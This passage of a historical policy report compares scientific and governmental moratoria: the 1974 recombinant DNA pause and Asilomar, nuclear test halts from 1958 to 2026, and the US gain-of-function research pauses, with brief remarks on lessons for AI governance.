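The committee published its request as a letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues, 1974), which asked scientists to defer two types of experiment. Type 1 experiments would give bacteria genes for antibiotic resistance or toxins that they did not already have, or create new combinations of resistance. Type 2 experiments would link DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer, to plasmids or other DNA that copies itself.

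The committee asked only for caution about putting animal DNA into bacteria. Many animal cells contain sequences that also occur in tumour viruses, so the committee said scientists should not undertake such work "lightly". Other recombinant DNA research could continue. The committee admitted that it was acting on "potential rather than demonstrated risk".

The moratorium would last until scientists had "better evaluated" the hazards or had adequate ways to stop the molecules from spreading. The letter did not specify how much evaluation was enough or who would judge it, but it called for an international meeting early in 1975 and asked NIH to set up a committee to write guidelines. The 1907 ban on bombing from balloons had also depended on a future conference, which never met. Berg's group began planning its meeting in September 1974, with NIH as the main sponsor.

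Ephraim Anderson, a British expert on gut bacteria, complained that the letter was pompous. The journal *Nature* had dropped a word from it, which made it appear to ban research that Anderson had done for years.

### Asilomar

The meeting ran from 24 to 27 February 1975 at the Asilomar conference centre on the Californian coast. The fullest account is *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (1991) by Fredrickson, who became director of NIH later in 1975. About 150 scientists received invitations, 90 of them American and the rest from 12 other countries. Berg chose the final list of leading molecular biologists. Sixteen journalists attended after agreeing to publish nothing until the end, and a small panel of lawyers spoke on the third evening. No organisations sent representatives, so nobody represented laboratory technicians or the towns around the laboratories.

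The organisers limited the discussion to accidents. Their published statement does not mention biological weapons or the genetic alteration of people. Science for the People, a group of politically active scientists, sent an open letter arguing that molecular biologists could not regulate this work wisely on their own and that the moratorium should continue until the public had a say. The participants received copies but never formally discussed the letter.

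The scientists at the meeting had trouble agreeing even about safety. On the second day James Watson, a co-discoverer of DNA's structure who had signed the 1974 letter, called for an end to the moratorium. Maxine Singer, one of the organisers, asked what had changed in six months. Watson also opposed the strict categories of restriction that one working group had proposed, and others feared that such rules would become law. The lawyers then described how courts might hold scientists liable for accidents and how government agencies might take over the rules. Fredrickson thought that this made the scientists more determined to settle the matter themselves.

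The idea of biological containment did the most to break the deadlock. Sydney Brenner, a molecular biologist from Cambridge in England, urged colleagues to breed bacteria and viruses too weak to survive outside a laboratory. If a sealed room failed, the escaped microbes would soon die and do little harm.

The organising committee stayed up on the last night of the conference to write a statement that matched the precautions to the estimated risk. The *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) set out four levels of precaution.

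| Estimated risk | Main precautions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Laboratory coats; no eating, drinking or smoking | Joining DNA from bacteria that already exchange genes in nature |
| Low | No sucking liquids into tubes by mouth; staff-only access | DNA from cold-blooded animals |
| Moderate | Gloves, safety cabinets, low air pressure and weakened microbes | Random pieces of mammal DNA; most animal virus DNA |
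| High | Air locks, showers on leaving, treated air and waste, and rigorously tested weakened microbes | Making the most dangerous human germs resistant to more drugs |

The statement still deferred some experiments regardless of the level of containment: cloning DNA from highly dangerous germs, cloning toxin genes, and growing more than ten litres of bacteria that could make harmful products.

On the last morning, nearly everyone supported Brenner's motion: "Work should proceed, but with appropriate safeguards; the pause is over." Only four or five people then voted against the statement as a whole. Two of them, Watson and Cohen, had signed the letter that began the moratorium. Cohen objected to approving a text without seeing its final wording.

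Strictly speaking, the scientists had not met either of the letter's ending conditions. They had learned little about the hazards in seven months, and according to the statement, nothing was known about whether bacteria carrying animal genes could infect higher organisms. Most of the weakened microbes did not exist yet, though participants expected to have them soon. But under the statement, the riskier work had to wait for them. By January 1977, NIH had certified only three combinations of weakened bacteria and carriers, according to *A Summary of the National Institutes of Health (USA) Guidelines* (Singer, 1977). Researchers who followed the statement could not clone random pieces of mammal DNA until such microbes were ready, so for some the pause lasted much longer than seven months.

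### The 1976 guidelines and their relaxation

NIH's new advisory committee met straight after Asilomar and adopted the statement as interim rules for the research it funded. Fredrickson issued full guidelines on 23 June 1976. They set four levels of physical containment, P1 to P4, and three of biological containment, EK1 to EK3. At EK2, no more than about one in 100 million microbes could be expected to survive outside the laboratory.

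The guidelines barred more than Asilomar had. Besides work with dangerous germs, potent toxins and large volumes of harmful cultures, they prohibited experiments likely to worsen plant diseases. They also prohibited giving microbes drug resistance that they could not acquire naturally, if this might compromise treatment, and releasing any recombinant organism into the environment. NIH acknowledged that its confidence in the rules rested "essentially upon the judgment of scientists", because there was little data. It therefore set strict precautions and promised to review them at least once a year.

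The new data were reassuring. In 1977 experts at a meeting in Falmouth, Massachusetts, concluded that K-12, the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli*, was very unlikely to turn into a dangerous gut germ. According to *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* (Johnson 1982), a briefing for Congress, NIH issued looser guidelines in December 1978, which also made further changes easier. It lowered the requirements for many K-12 experiments in January 1980 and for other host cells that November. In July 1981 it exempted K-12 research, which made up about 80% of all recombinant DNA studies.

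In 1981 David Baltimore, another signatory of the 1974 letter, and Allen Campbell proposed making the guidelines voluntary. The advisory committee refused, voting 17 to 3 for a version that stayed mandatory for institutions with NIH funding. In 1982 it also decided not to add a ban on using recombinant DNA for weapons, because the broad wording of the Biological Weapons Convention already covered such use.

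NIH first loosened its rules before it had all the evidence it had once wanted. The 1974 letter had called for a programme of experiments to measure the hazards, but NIH did not publish its plan for a risk assessment programme until April 1979, four months after the first relaxation. The relaxation still looks justified, because the safety record stayed clean after NIH lifted most of the precautions. A clean record under strict containment might only have shown that the containment worked. The National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981* found that three decades of this research had not accidentally produced an epidemic germ.

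### Breaches, private firms and the Cambridge moratorium

Berg later wrote that the 1974 moratorium was "universally observed" by universities and companies. Cook-Deegan, in *Do Research Moratoria Work?*, a paper for an American bioethics commission, also found no known violations. But nobody inspected laboratories, and neither Berg nor anyone else could have known what secret Soviet weapons laboratories were doing. The claim is more convincing for open research, where scientists had to publish to get credit. Some scientists also had work to give up, including Roy Curtiss, a microbiologist at the University of Alabama, who pledged to stop Type 1 experiments already under way.

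Compliance with the guidelines was less perfect. In early 1977 Axel Ullrich, at the University of California, San Francisco, cloned the rat insulin gene using a plasmid that NIH's committee had approved but its director had not yet certified. A colleague made the same mistake with another gene. Cook-Deegan judges the breach inadvertent at first. The laboratory knew by 4 February that the plasmid lacked certification, but Ullrich did not destroy the bacteria until 19 March. He then repeated the work with a certified plasmid that was technically less safe. The laboratory's directors announced the result in May without mentioning the breach, which a reporter for *Science* revealed in September.

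Charles Thomas of Harvard Medical School, who thought the dangers were imaginary, came under investigation because NIH had no signed safety agreement on file for his experiments. The agency held up his funding for that work for five months. It then found "no evidence" that his laboratory had broken the guidelines (Hays, *NIH Restores Funding to Former Harvard Scientist*). At the University of California, San Diego, Ian Kennedy admitted accidentally cloning the wrong virus in violation of the rules (AP, *Scientist responsible for faulty cloning suspended*).

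Cook-Deegan counts one deliberate violation, which took place outside the laboratory. In 1980 Martin Cline, a physician at the University of California, Los Angeles, put recombinant DNA into two patients with an inherited blood disease, one in Israel and one in Italy. He broke both the DNA guidelines and the rules on human experiments. He resigned as head of his department and lost several grants.

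NIH could punish Cline because it funded research, but it had no such power over companies. The guidelines at first applied only to NIH-funded work, and other federal agencies later applied them to their own grants. Most companies chose to comply, according to Johnson, but no federal law required them to. Members of Congress introduced at least twelve bills on recombinant DNA between 1976 and 1979, including one for a total moratorium, but none passed. A 1980 bill that would have required private researchers to at least notify the government also failed. Fredrickson preferred guidelines because NIH could revise them faster than Congress could amend a law, and NIH did loosen them repeatedly after 1978.

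Some local governments did not wait for Congress. In the summer of 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, home to Harvard and MIT, imposed a three-month moratorium on recombinant DNA research and later extended it by four months (The Harvard Crimson's *Red Tape and DNA*). Mayor Alfred Vellucci had wanted a ban. A citizens' board heard 75 hours of testimony and unanimously concluded in January 1977 that the work could go ahead under rules slightly stricter than NIH's. The council adopted almost all of its advice in February, and even Vellucci voted in favour, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Testing ‘God’s Law’*.

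Cambridge had a fixed-term moratorium, and it held too. The council used the time to get advice from people who did not do the research, and those advisers largely agreed with the experts at Asilomar.

### Why the 1974 moratorium held

In 1974 few people could do recombinant DNA experiments, and many of them knew one another. NIH funded the vast majority of recombinant DNA projects and relied on other scientists to judge grant applications, so a researcher who broke the moratorium would soon have needed the approval of people who had kept it. Commercial pressure was weak because nobody had yet found a practical use for the technique.

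Scientists also gave up little by complying, because the moratorium covered two types of experiment and left them free to do related work. Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, attributes the wide compliance partly to a shared understanding that the pause was temporary. The planned meeting gave people who wanted to resume a reason to help write the rules, since agreeing on precautions was the quickest respectable way back to work. Compliance would probably have weakened during a longer halt. Watson had signed the letter in July and wanted the moratorium over by February.

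The same features limit what the case proves. Seven months is a short test, even in a fast-moving field, and the people who stopped were the ones who had raised the alarm. Still, some of them had experiments ready to run and rivals who might have run those experiments first, so their compliance is better evidence than the compliance of the many states that renounced biological weapons they had never wanted.

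### Who decided, and what they left out

Erwin Chargaff, a prominent biochemist, thought it a conflict of interest for NIH to regulate research that it also paid for. More broadly, critics complained that scientists had kept control by choosing a question that only they could answer. Asilomar reduced a years-long argument about the ethics of genetic engineering to the question of how to keep microbes inside a laboratory. *Shifting Values and Shifting Risks*, a history of the debate in Germany and the United States, describes wide discussion of "human genetic engineering" by the early 1970s. *A Controversy On Tape* lists other questions that were open at the time, such as whether it was right to move genes between species at all.

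Defenders can answer that the narrow question was the urgent one, and that 150 people could hardly have settled the ethics of altering human beings in four days. The scientists also put off the experiments they thought most dangerous before anyone forced them to. The public got a say later, through local hearings and Congress. In 1978 the government added 14 members to NIH's advisory committee, six of them not biologists. Fredrickson had doubted that lay members could follow the science, but came to think they eased the political conflict.

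This argument defends the pause well, but it is less convincing about the choice of whom to invite to Asilomar. The Cambridge board showed that ordinary citizens could weigh the technical evidence. The questions Asilomar neglected also came back quickly. After the Cline case and a letter to President Jimmy Carter from Protestant, Catholic and Jewish leaders, NIH's committee had to take on the review of human gene therapy, and Asilomar had left it no guidance for doing so.

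Asilomar's fiftieth anniversary revived the argument about the meeting. In *Taking responsibility*, Hurlbut (2025) argues that its legacy is a model of scientists governing themselves, more than any particular rule, and calls its reputation "near-mythic". In *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will*, Cobb (2025) suggests that anyone who uses insulin should be grateful for Asilomar, since engineered microbes now make the drug. Scientists still invoke the meeting when a new technology alarms them, as gene-editing researchers did in 2015.

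In February 2025 about 300 people attended an anniversary conference at Asilomar. The organisers invited a broader group than Berg had, and the agenda included biological weapons, artificial intelligence and the release of engineered organisms (Science History Institute's *2025 Gordon Cain Conference*). The microbiologist Michael Imperiale told Michigan Public (2025) that researchers alone should no longer decide how science proceeds. He found it hard to imagine a repeat of 1975, because the tools are now cheap and widespread. The participants produced no joint statement, according to Inf'OGM, a campaign site on genetically modified organisms. Berg's committee got its statement in 1975 by inviting specialists and asking them one question, and its critics object to both choices.

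## Nuclear tests: a moratorium that broke in 1961 and those that began in the 1990s

The nuclear powers have twice stopped testing weapons while negotiating a treaty to ban the tests. They were rivals, whereas the scientists who paused recombinant DNA work mostly knew one another and depended on the same funders. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing in 1958, but that halt collapsed in 1961. Those three countries, France and China carried out their last known tests between 1990 and 1996. Both halts began as short moratoria that governments declared without a treaty or inspectors, so their legal design cannot explain why only the second lasted.

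### A one-year halt that outlived its term

In 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test contaminated the Marshall Islands and a Japanese fishing boat with fallout, and public pressure for a test ban grew. In August 1958 Soviet and Western scientists agreed in Geneva that it was technically possible to police a ban. US President Eisenhower (1958) then offered, in *Statement by the President Following the Geneva Meeting of Experts*, to stop testing for one year from the start of treaty talks, unless the Soviet Union resumed testing. He would extend the halt a year at a time if an inspection system was working and the countries were making progress on wider arms control.

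The nuclear powers tested heavily before the talks opened on 31 October. The Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Testing Tally* counts 116 explosions in 1958, more than twice as many as the year before. The Soviet Union kept testing into November. In *Statement by the President Concerning the Continued Testing of Nuclear Weapons*, Eisenhower (1958) said that this released the United States from its offer, but that he had decided to continue the halt "for the time being". The Soviet tests soon stopped, and no country tested in 1959.

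The talks stalled over underground tests. Underground explosions shake the ground much as small earthquakes do, and the two sides disagreed about how well seismic instruments could tell them apart. The worse the instruments were, the more a treaty would need inspectors on Soviet soil. Some American politicians wanted to resume testing. According to Time, Nelson Rockefeller, the governor of New York, argued on television in late 1959 that the country must not fall behind in nuclear technology and could test underground.

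On 29 December 1959, Eisenhower announced in *Statement by the President on the Expiration of the Voluntary Moratorium* (1959) that the American halt would expire in two days. He blamed "politically guided" Soviet experts for the deadlock. He said the United States was "free to resume" testing but would announce any decision to do so in advance, and that it would continue weapons research in the laboratory. From January 1960, the American halt therefore had no end date or condition for ending it, apart from the promise to give notice.

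France, which had not joined the halt, exploded its first bomb in Algeria on 13 February 1960. It tested twice more that year and twice in 1961. These tests let Moscow argue that the West was still testing, even though the Americans and British had stopped.

A treaty still looked possible in early 1960. The United States proposed a ban on all tests that other countries could reliably detect, and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, responded well to a modified version. But on 1 May the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane over its territory, which led to the collapse of a planned summit in Paris. By the summer of 1961 the two countries were in a crisis over Berlin. At the end of August the Soviet Union announced that it would resume testing, and it did so on 1 September. The United States resumed testing the same month.

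The Soviet Union conducted 59 tests in the last four months of 1961, including the largest nuclear explosion in history, estimated at 50 to 58 megatons. The United States conducted ten. In 1962 the nuclear powers tested 178 times, more than in any other year.

The Soviet Union did not break a treaty when it resumed testing, and the American commitment had expired 20 months earlier. But the Soviet Union could hardly have organised 59 tests in four months without preparing during the halt that began in 1958, which had no rule against preparations and no way to detect them. Finke fears that AI developers would prepare in the same way under a temporary limit.

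### The 1963 treaty moved the tests underground

In July 1963 American, British and Soviet negotiators met in Moscow to try again for a complete ban. They still could not agree on inspections, so within ten days they settled for a ban on tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. Countries could detect these tests from a distance, partly because the explosions spread radioactive debris. The Limited Test Ban Treaty took effect that October and has no end date.

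The treaty did much for public health, because its three original parties stopped testing in the open air. France and China did not join and kept testing in the atmosphere, France until 1974 and China until 1980. The treaty did much less to slow the arms race. Of the 2,056 tests in the Arms Control Association tally, 1,456 took place after 1963, nearly all of them underground. The negotiators had banned the tests they could verify, but underground tests remained legal and were enough for developing new weapons.

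Later attempts to close this gap failed or fell short. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty limiting underground tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the Hiroshima bomb, but it did not take effect until 1990. The Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev declared a halt to Soviet testing in 1985 and kept to it throughout 1986. The United States carried out 14 tests that year, and the Soviet Union resumed testing in 1987, carrying out 23 tests.

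### How the halts of the 1990s began

Gorbachev's next moratorium was more successful, partly because he was losing his main test site, in Kazakhstan. Protesters in Kazakhstan, then a Soviet republic, had forced the government to cancel 11 of 18 planned tests in 1989, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Testing and Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty (CTBT) Timeline*. The site closed in August 1991. That October, Gorbachev announced a one-year moratorium and invited the United States to join. France declared its own moratorium in April 1992, and Boris Yeltsin extended Russia's in June.

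In the United States, Congress imposed a moratorium through a law that President George H. W. Bush reluctantly signed on 2 October 1992. The law stopped tests for nine months and required talks on a treaty. It then allowed tests only under strict conditions, and banned them entirely after 30 September 1996 "unless a foreign state conducts a nuclear test after this date". The United States had conducted its last test on 23 September 1992.

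Because the halt was due to expire after nine months, both sides fought over whether to extend it. In April 1993 *The Washington Post* revealed that President Bill Clinton's officials had drafted a plan to resume testing and negotiate a treaty that allowed explosions of up to one kiloton. Campaigners and members of Congress objected. In July Clinton extended the halt through 1994 unless another country tested. China tested that October, but Clinton kept the halt in place and extended it again in 1995.

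France and China each wanted more tests before they stopped. China tested in May 1995, the day after the conference that made the Non-Proliferation Treaty permanent. A month later the new French president, Jacques Chirac, announced that France would resume testing before signing a test ban. Consumers around the world boycotted French goods, but France carried out six tests, the last on 27 January 1996. China carried out its last on 29 July that year. These tests did not release the United States from its own ban, because the 1992 American law had set a date four years ahead and left room for final tests before then.

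On a plain reading, the exception in that law ended the legal ban on American tests in 1998, when India and Pakistan tested. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Tests* (2025) describes the present halt as voluntary. Congress moved the provision to another part of the code in December 2025 but kept the 1996 date, as the U.S. Code's *Testing of nuclear weapons* (2025) shows. The American halt has therefore depended on the choices of successive presidents for most of its duration.

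### A permanent ban that has not entered into force

Talks on the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) began in Geneva in January 1994. The American government at first wanted a ten-year treaty, but accepted a permanent one in January 1995. The nuclear powers also wanted the treaty to allow very small tests. After the outcry over the French tests, France and then the United States and Britain agreed to ban explosions of any size.

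India objected that the treaty did not commit the nuclear powers to disarm by a set date. In August 1996 India and Iran blocked it in Geneva, where decisions required consensus. Australia took the text to the United Nations General Assembly, which approved it by 158 votes to 3 on 10 September. The treaty opened for signature two weeks later.

The General Assembly vote got around India's veto in Geneva, but the treaty's entry-into-force rule gave it a second. The CTBT takes effect only after 44 named countries, all with nuclear technology, have ratified it, so any one of them can keep it out of force. Nine of those ratifications are missing. India, Pakistan and North Korea have never signed. The United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel have signed without ratifying, and Russia has revoked its ratification.

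This rule was meant to ensure that the ban included the countries able to test, since it would be worth little without them. But it also lets any one of the 44 block the treaty, however many other countries ratify. By September 2026, 179 countries had ratified, according to the Russian newspaper Kommersant, yet the treaty was no closer to taking effect than in 2012, when eight of the 44 had not ratified.

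The US Senate rejected the CTBT on 13 October 1999. Republican leaders had refused to hold hearings for two years. By the time Democrats prepared a resolution calling for a vote by the following March, Republicans had already lined up the 34 senators needed to defeat the treaty, and they offered a vote within days. Sixty-two senators then asked for a delay, but a handful of opponents threatened to block any postponement. The treaty needed 67 votes and got 48, with 51 against. Critics doubted that the United States could detect cheating, or that it could keep its own weapons reliable without tests. In 2002 the National Academy of Sciences concluded that the United States did not need tests to keep its weapons reliable and that other countries had limited scope to cheat, but the Senate has never voted on the treaty again.

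Russia ratified the treaty in 2000 and withdrew its ratification in November 2023, saying that it wanted parity with the United States. It remains a signatory and promised not to test unless the Americans did. Under the law of treaties, a country that has signed a treaty but not ratified it has a duty not to defeat the treaty's purpose. In 2016 the five permanent members of the Security Council agreed that a nuclear test would defeat this treaty's purpose. A signatory's duty ends if it makes clear that it does not intend to join. The American position in 2025, that it was "not currently pursuing" ratification, does not seem to go that far.

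### Ten tests since 1996

The Arms Control Association counts ten tests since the treaty opened for signature, all by countries that never signed it.

| Country | Total tests | Last known test | Tests since September 1996 | Position on the CTBT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1,030 | September 1992 | 0 | Signed |
| Soviet Union/Russia | 715 | October 1990 | 0 | Signed; ratification revoked |
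| France | 210 | January 1996 | 0 | Ratified |
| Britain | 45 | November 1991 | 0 | Ratified |
| China | 45 | July 1996 | 0 | Signed |
| North Korea | 6 | September 2017 | 6 | Not signed |
| India | 3 | May 1998 | 2 | Not signed |
| Pakistan | 2 | May 1998 | 2 | Not signed |

The tally treats explosions set off together as one test. India announced five explosions in 1998 and Pakistan six, but the tally counts two tests for each country because each set off its bombs on two days. On 14 January 2026, the current period without a known nuclear test became the longest since 1945, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *The Nuclear Testing Moratorium Passes a Milestone* (2026).

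### What changed after 1961

The end of the Cold War best explains why the test moratoria of the 1990s began. Gorbachev's 1985 moratorium failed because the United States would not join it. His 1991 offer came as the Soviet Union was falling apart, and the U.S. Congress took it up over the president's objections. The Berlin crisis had given both governments reasons to show their strength in 1961, but thirty years later neither was preparing a new generation of weapons to fight the other.

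The nuclear powers also had less to learn from testing in the 1990s than in 1958. In 1958 the hydrogen bomb was six years old, and Britain had just tested its first. The United States had exploded more than a thousand devices by 1992, and Clinton could say that its arsenal was safe and reliable without further tests. A halt also preserved the lead of countries with tested designs. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty Fact Sheet* (2017) notes that advanced nuclear states can maintain their arsenals without tests, while less advanced ones would struggle to prove an entirely new weapon. This helps explain why the United States supported a ban and why India complained that it was unfair.

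Simulation came later, as a result of the halt. In 1993 Clinton started a programme to maintain the weapons through computer models and laboratory experiments. Some of these experiments are subcritical tests, in which conventional explosives compress nuclear material without starting a self-sustaining chain reaction. The United States had carried out 34 of them by May 2024. The heads of the weapons laboratories report to the president each year on the condition of the stockpile, and American officials have not found a technical need to resume explosive testing. Because the laboratories kept their work and their budgets, they had less reason to oppose the halt.

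Detection has improved even more. The CTBTO, the organisation set up to implement the treaty, runs a network that will have 337 stations and laboratories when complete. Seismic stations record waves in the ground, underwater microphones and infrasound sensors detect explosions in the sea and air, and other stations detect radioactive particles and gases. *Statement by Robert Floyd, Executive Secretary of the CTBTO* (Floyd, 2026) puts the network's general detection limit at about 500 tonnes of TNT, roughly 3 percent of the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. The network detected all six North Korean tests, the first when it was only partly built.

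Governments built the network after the moratoria began, so it cannot be the reason they started, but it has made them easier to keep. Each nuclear power can now be fairly sure that its rivals have not secretly carried out a large test, whereas in 1959 none could be confident of this for underground tests. But detection deters only countries that fear the consequences of being caught, and it did not deter North Korea, which announced its tests.

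### The threats of late 2025 and the disputed small tests

At the end of October 2025 President Donald Trump wrote on social media that he had told the Department of War to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. Russia had just tested a nuclear-powered missile and torpedo, but had not exploded a warhead. Lewis and Stein (2025), in *A Return to Nuclear Testing*, point out that the Energy Department, not the military, is responsible for nuclear explosions, and that the military already tests its missiles regularly. Within days the energy secretary said that the new tests would not involve nuclear explosions. President Vladimir Putin nonetheless ordered Russian officials to prepare options for resuming tests.

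Some former American officials want explosive tests. One argued in 2024 that the United States should test new weapons to stay ahead of Russia and China combined, and advocates in 2020 thought a test might persuade both countries to negotiate. Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, replies that renewed testing would help America's rivals more, because they have tested less and have weaker computer models. Hecker's case is strongest for China, which has carried out 45 tests to America's 1,030. In *Preserving the Moratorium on Explosive Nuclear Weapons Testing*, Rusten (2026) likewise thinks that China has the most to gain from a return to testing, but that it is very unlikely to go first.

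In February 2026 the American official Thomas DiNanno accused China of secretly conducting a nuclear test on 22 June 2020 and preparing for others with yields in the hundreds of tons. He said China had muffled its tests by setting them off in large underground cavities, a method known as decoupling. China called the accusation an outright lie and a pretext for American tests.

The seismic evidence is inconclusive. The CTBTO's network recorded two very small events that day, 12 seconds apart, but Floyd (2026) said they were far too weak for anyone to identify their cause from those data alone. *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026) reports that NORSAR, a Norwegian seismology foundation, found a signal that could fit either an explosion or an earthquake, and could neither confirm nor refute the claim. Liang also cites a National Academies estimate that decoupling in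 rock like that at the Chinese site can make an explosion look 20 to 40 times smaller. A 300-ton blast would then look like one of 8 to 15 tons.

The National Academies found that explosions below 100 tons could help a country check the safety of its weapons or develop simple low-yield ones, while explosions above that size could help it improve more advanced designs. Neither would replace the large tests that countries once used to develop hydrogen bombs, so even if the accusation is true, the halt has sharply limited what China can do.

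American reports have also said since 2019 that Russia has carried out experiments with a small nuclear yield, which Russia denies. Part of the dispute may be about definitions. The United States says the CTBT bans any self-sustaining chain reaction, however small, but the National Academies suggested that Russia and China might consider some tiny explosions permissible. Inspectors could help resolve such disputes, but the treaty allows inspections only once it is in force. In November 2026 about 250 experts from more than 60 countries, including Russia, practised an inspection in Namibia, Floyd told Kommersant.

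The halt was still in place in late 2026. In March an American official said the government had made no decision on a testing programme and did not rule out underground explosions, according to Republic World's *'Made No Decision...'* (2026). In September Daryl Kimball said in the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026) that the administration had taken no active steps to resume testing that year but was probably still exploring its options. The Congressional Research Service reports that the United States would need two to three years to prepare a test. If so, other countries would have far more warning of an American test than the Soviet Union gave in 1961, though they could use the time to prepare their own tests.

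Countries could check each other's small tests without waiting for the treaty. In 2023 Jill Hruby, then head of the American nuclear weapons agency, suggested that the United States, Russia and China let each other bring radiation detectors to their subcritical experiments. *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* (Atwood and Winkie, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the American and Chinese governments were discussing visits to each other's nuclear sites. Visits that included test sites and allowed radiation measurements could show whether current experiments produce a nuclear yield, but they would probably not reveal what happened at the Chinese site in 2020.

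## Pathogen research: pauses tied to new oversight rules

Since 2012, scientists or the US government have paused part of the research on dangerous germs three times while officials wrote new safety rules, much as biologists paused their own work in 1974. Many hundreds of laboratories study such germs, whereas only eight countries have ever tested a nuclear weapon.

The dispute is about gain-of-function research, which gives an organism new or stronger abilities. Most of it is harmless, but a small part could make a germ deadlier or more contagious. Defenders say the research helps health officials recognise dangerous strains in nature and prepare vaccines. Critics fear that an altered germ could escape, or that someone could copy the work to make a weapon.

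| Pause | What it covered | Ending condition | Who judged that it was met |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2012 to January 2013 | Work on making H5N1 bird flu spread more easily between mammals | At first 60 days, later a review of safety conditions by governments | The researchers, country by country |
| October 2014 to December 2017 | American-funded work on influenza, SARS and MERS viruses | A new review policy | The American health department |
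| From May 2025 | American-funded "dangerous gain-of-function" research on any germ or toxin | A new policy, and since July 2026 also agency guidance and a review body | The White House and the funding agencies |

### The flu researchers' pause of 2012

In late 2011 two teams were about to publish studies of how H5N1 bird flu might come to spread between mammals. Ron Fouchier led one in Rotterdam, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka led the other at universities in Wisconsin and Tokyo. On 20 December the American government asked the journals *Nature* and *Science* to print only the main conclusions, as Scientific American's *Scientists Call for 60-Day Suspension of Mutant Flu Research* (2012) reports. The government's biosecurity advisers feared that others could use the details to repeat the work.

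A month later, 39 flu researchers announced a voluntary 60-day halt, according to AsianScientist (2012). They would do no work leading to H5N1 strains that spread more easily between mammals. They would also stop live experiments with the strains the two teams already had (University of Wisconsin–Madison, *Flu researchers pause for thought*, 2012).

Unlike the scientists of 1974, the flu researchers who signed the pause mainly wanted time to explain the benefits of their work and the precautions they already took. They did not concede that their critics were right. In CIDRAP's *Researchers announce pause in controversial H5N1 studies*, Fouchier admits that they feared a government move to stop the research and calls it "a pity that it has come to this". Within days, according to KFF, Kawaoka argued that it would be "irresponsible" not to continue studying the virus.

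Sixty days was too short even for that. In February a World Health Organization meeting, made up mostly of flu specialists, recommended a longer pause and full publication. The American advisers changed their minds in March after reading revised versions, and both papers had appeared in full by June. The researchers extended their pause while governments reviewed laboratory safety, which made the fixed-term moratorium conditional.

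The researchers ended their pause on avian flu transmission studies in January 2013, after almost exactly a year. Fouchier, García-Sastre and colleagues declared in *Transmission Studies Resume for Avian Flu* that its aims had been met "in some countries" and nearly met in others. Scientists in countries that had not yet decided on their rules were to keep waiting, and so were those using American funding. The US health department finished its rules for funding such work the following month.

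The pause held, and nobody has reported a breach. The two laboratories best placed to break the pause had led it. The researchers decided for themselves when to end it, but they made resuming work in each country depend on a decision by its government, a check that the biologists at Asilomar did not have.

The pause did less to address the original worry. The details that the American government had wanted to keep out of print were published while it was in effect. The American rules applied only to research funded by the health department, and both the pause and the rules covered a single virus. When another bird flu strain, H7N9, began infecting people in 2013, Fouchier, Kawaoka and others announced plans for similar experiments on it. The department then had to extend its review to that strain.

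### The American funding pause of 2014

The next pause followed safety breaches at federal laboratories handling anthrax and bird flu, according to *U.S. lifts funding ban on studies that enhance dangerous germs* (Steenhuysen, 2017). On 17 October 2014, the American government stopped new funding for studies reasonably expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more contagious in mammals. It asked researchers already funded for such work to stop voluntarily.

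The pause stopped 21 projects, according to Scientific American's *U.S. Lifts Moratorium on Funding Controversial, High-Risk Virus Research*. Agencies could exempt work urgently needed for public health or national security, and NIH eventually exempted ten projects, five on influenza and five on MERS. Virologists had complained that the pause was holding up research needed to develop MERS drugs and vaccines. The number of exemptions suggests that the original definition was too broad or that the exemption was generous.

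Scientists had already divided over the issue that summer. The Cambridge Working Group, whose members included the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, wanted to curtail experiments that created potential pandemic pathogens until someone had objectively assessed the risks and looked for safer ways to get the same benefits. A rival group, Scientists for Science, replied that laboratories could do such work safely and that existing rules were enough.

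The government's biosecurity advisers reported in May 2016 that only a small part of gain-of-function research needed extra oversight. In January 2017 the White House told agencies what a review system should contain and said they could lift the pause once they had adopted one. The health department adopted its system in December 2017, and NIH ended the pause on the same day, as NIH's *Notice Announcing the Removal of the Funding Pause for Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2017) records.

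The 2017 policy, known as the P3CO framework, applied to any germ that had been enhanced in a way that made it likely to spread widely and cause severe disease in people, so it covered more than the three viruses in the pause. BioCentury's *Federal funding ban lifted for pathogen research* (2017) describes an expert panel that would examine a proposal's safety, ethics, risks and benefits before the department considered it. Among other things, applicants had to show that no safer method could answer their question.

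This condition for ending the pause was much clearer than the one in the 1974 letter, because anyone could check whether the government had published a review policy. But a published policy shows only that a procedure exists, not that the research has become safer. The department that funded the research also wrote the policy that let it resume funding, the same conflict of interest that Erwin Chargaff had complained about in the 1970s.

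The policy also did little to prevent accidents like those that had prompted the pause, because it reviewed grant proposals for work on enhanced pathogens, while the accidents involved careless handling of ordinary ones. CIDRAP's *Feds lift gain-of-function research pause, offer guidance* reports that experts welcomed the framework, though some thought it left important questions open, such as how journals should responsibly report the results.

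Secrecy was a bigger problem. The department did not name the members of its review panel or publish their assessments. In 2019 a journalist at *Science* revealed that the panel had approved new work by both Kawaoka's and Fouchier's laboratories without a public announcement. Lipsitch and others objected that the public could not judge a decision it had not heard about. By 2021 the panel had reviewed just three projects, because it saw only those the funding agencies chose to send it.

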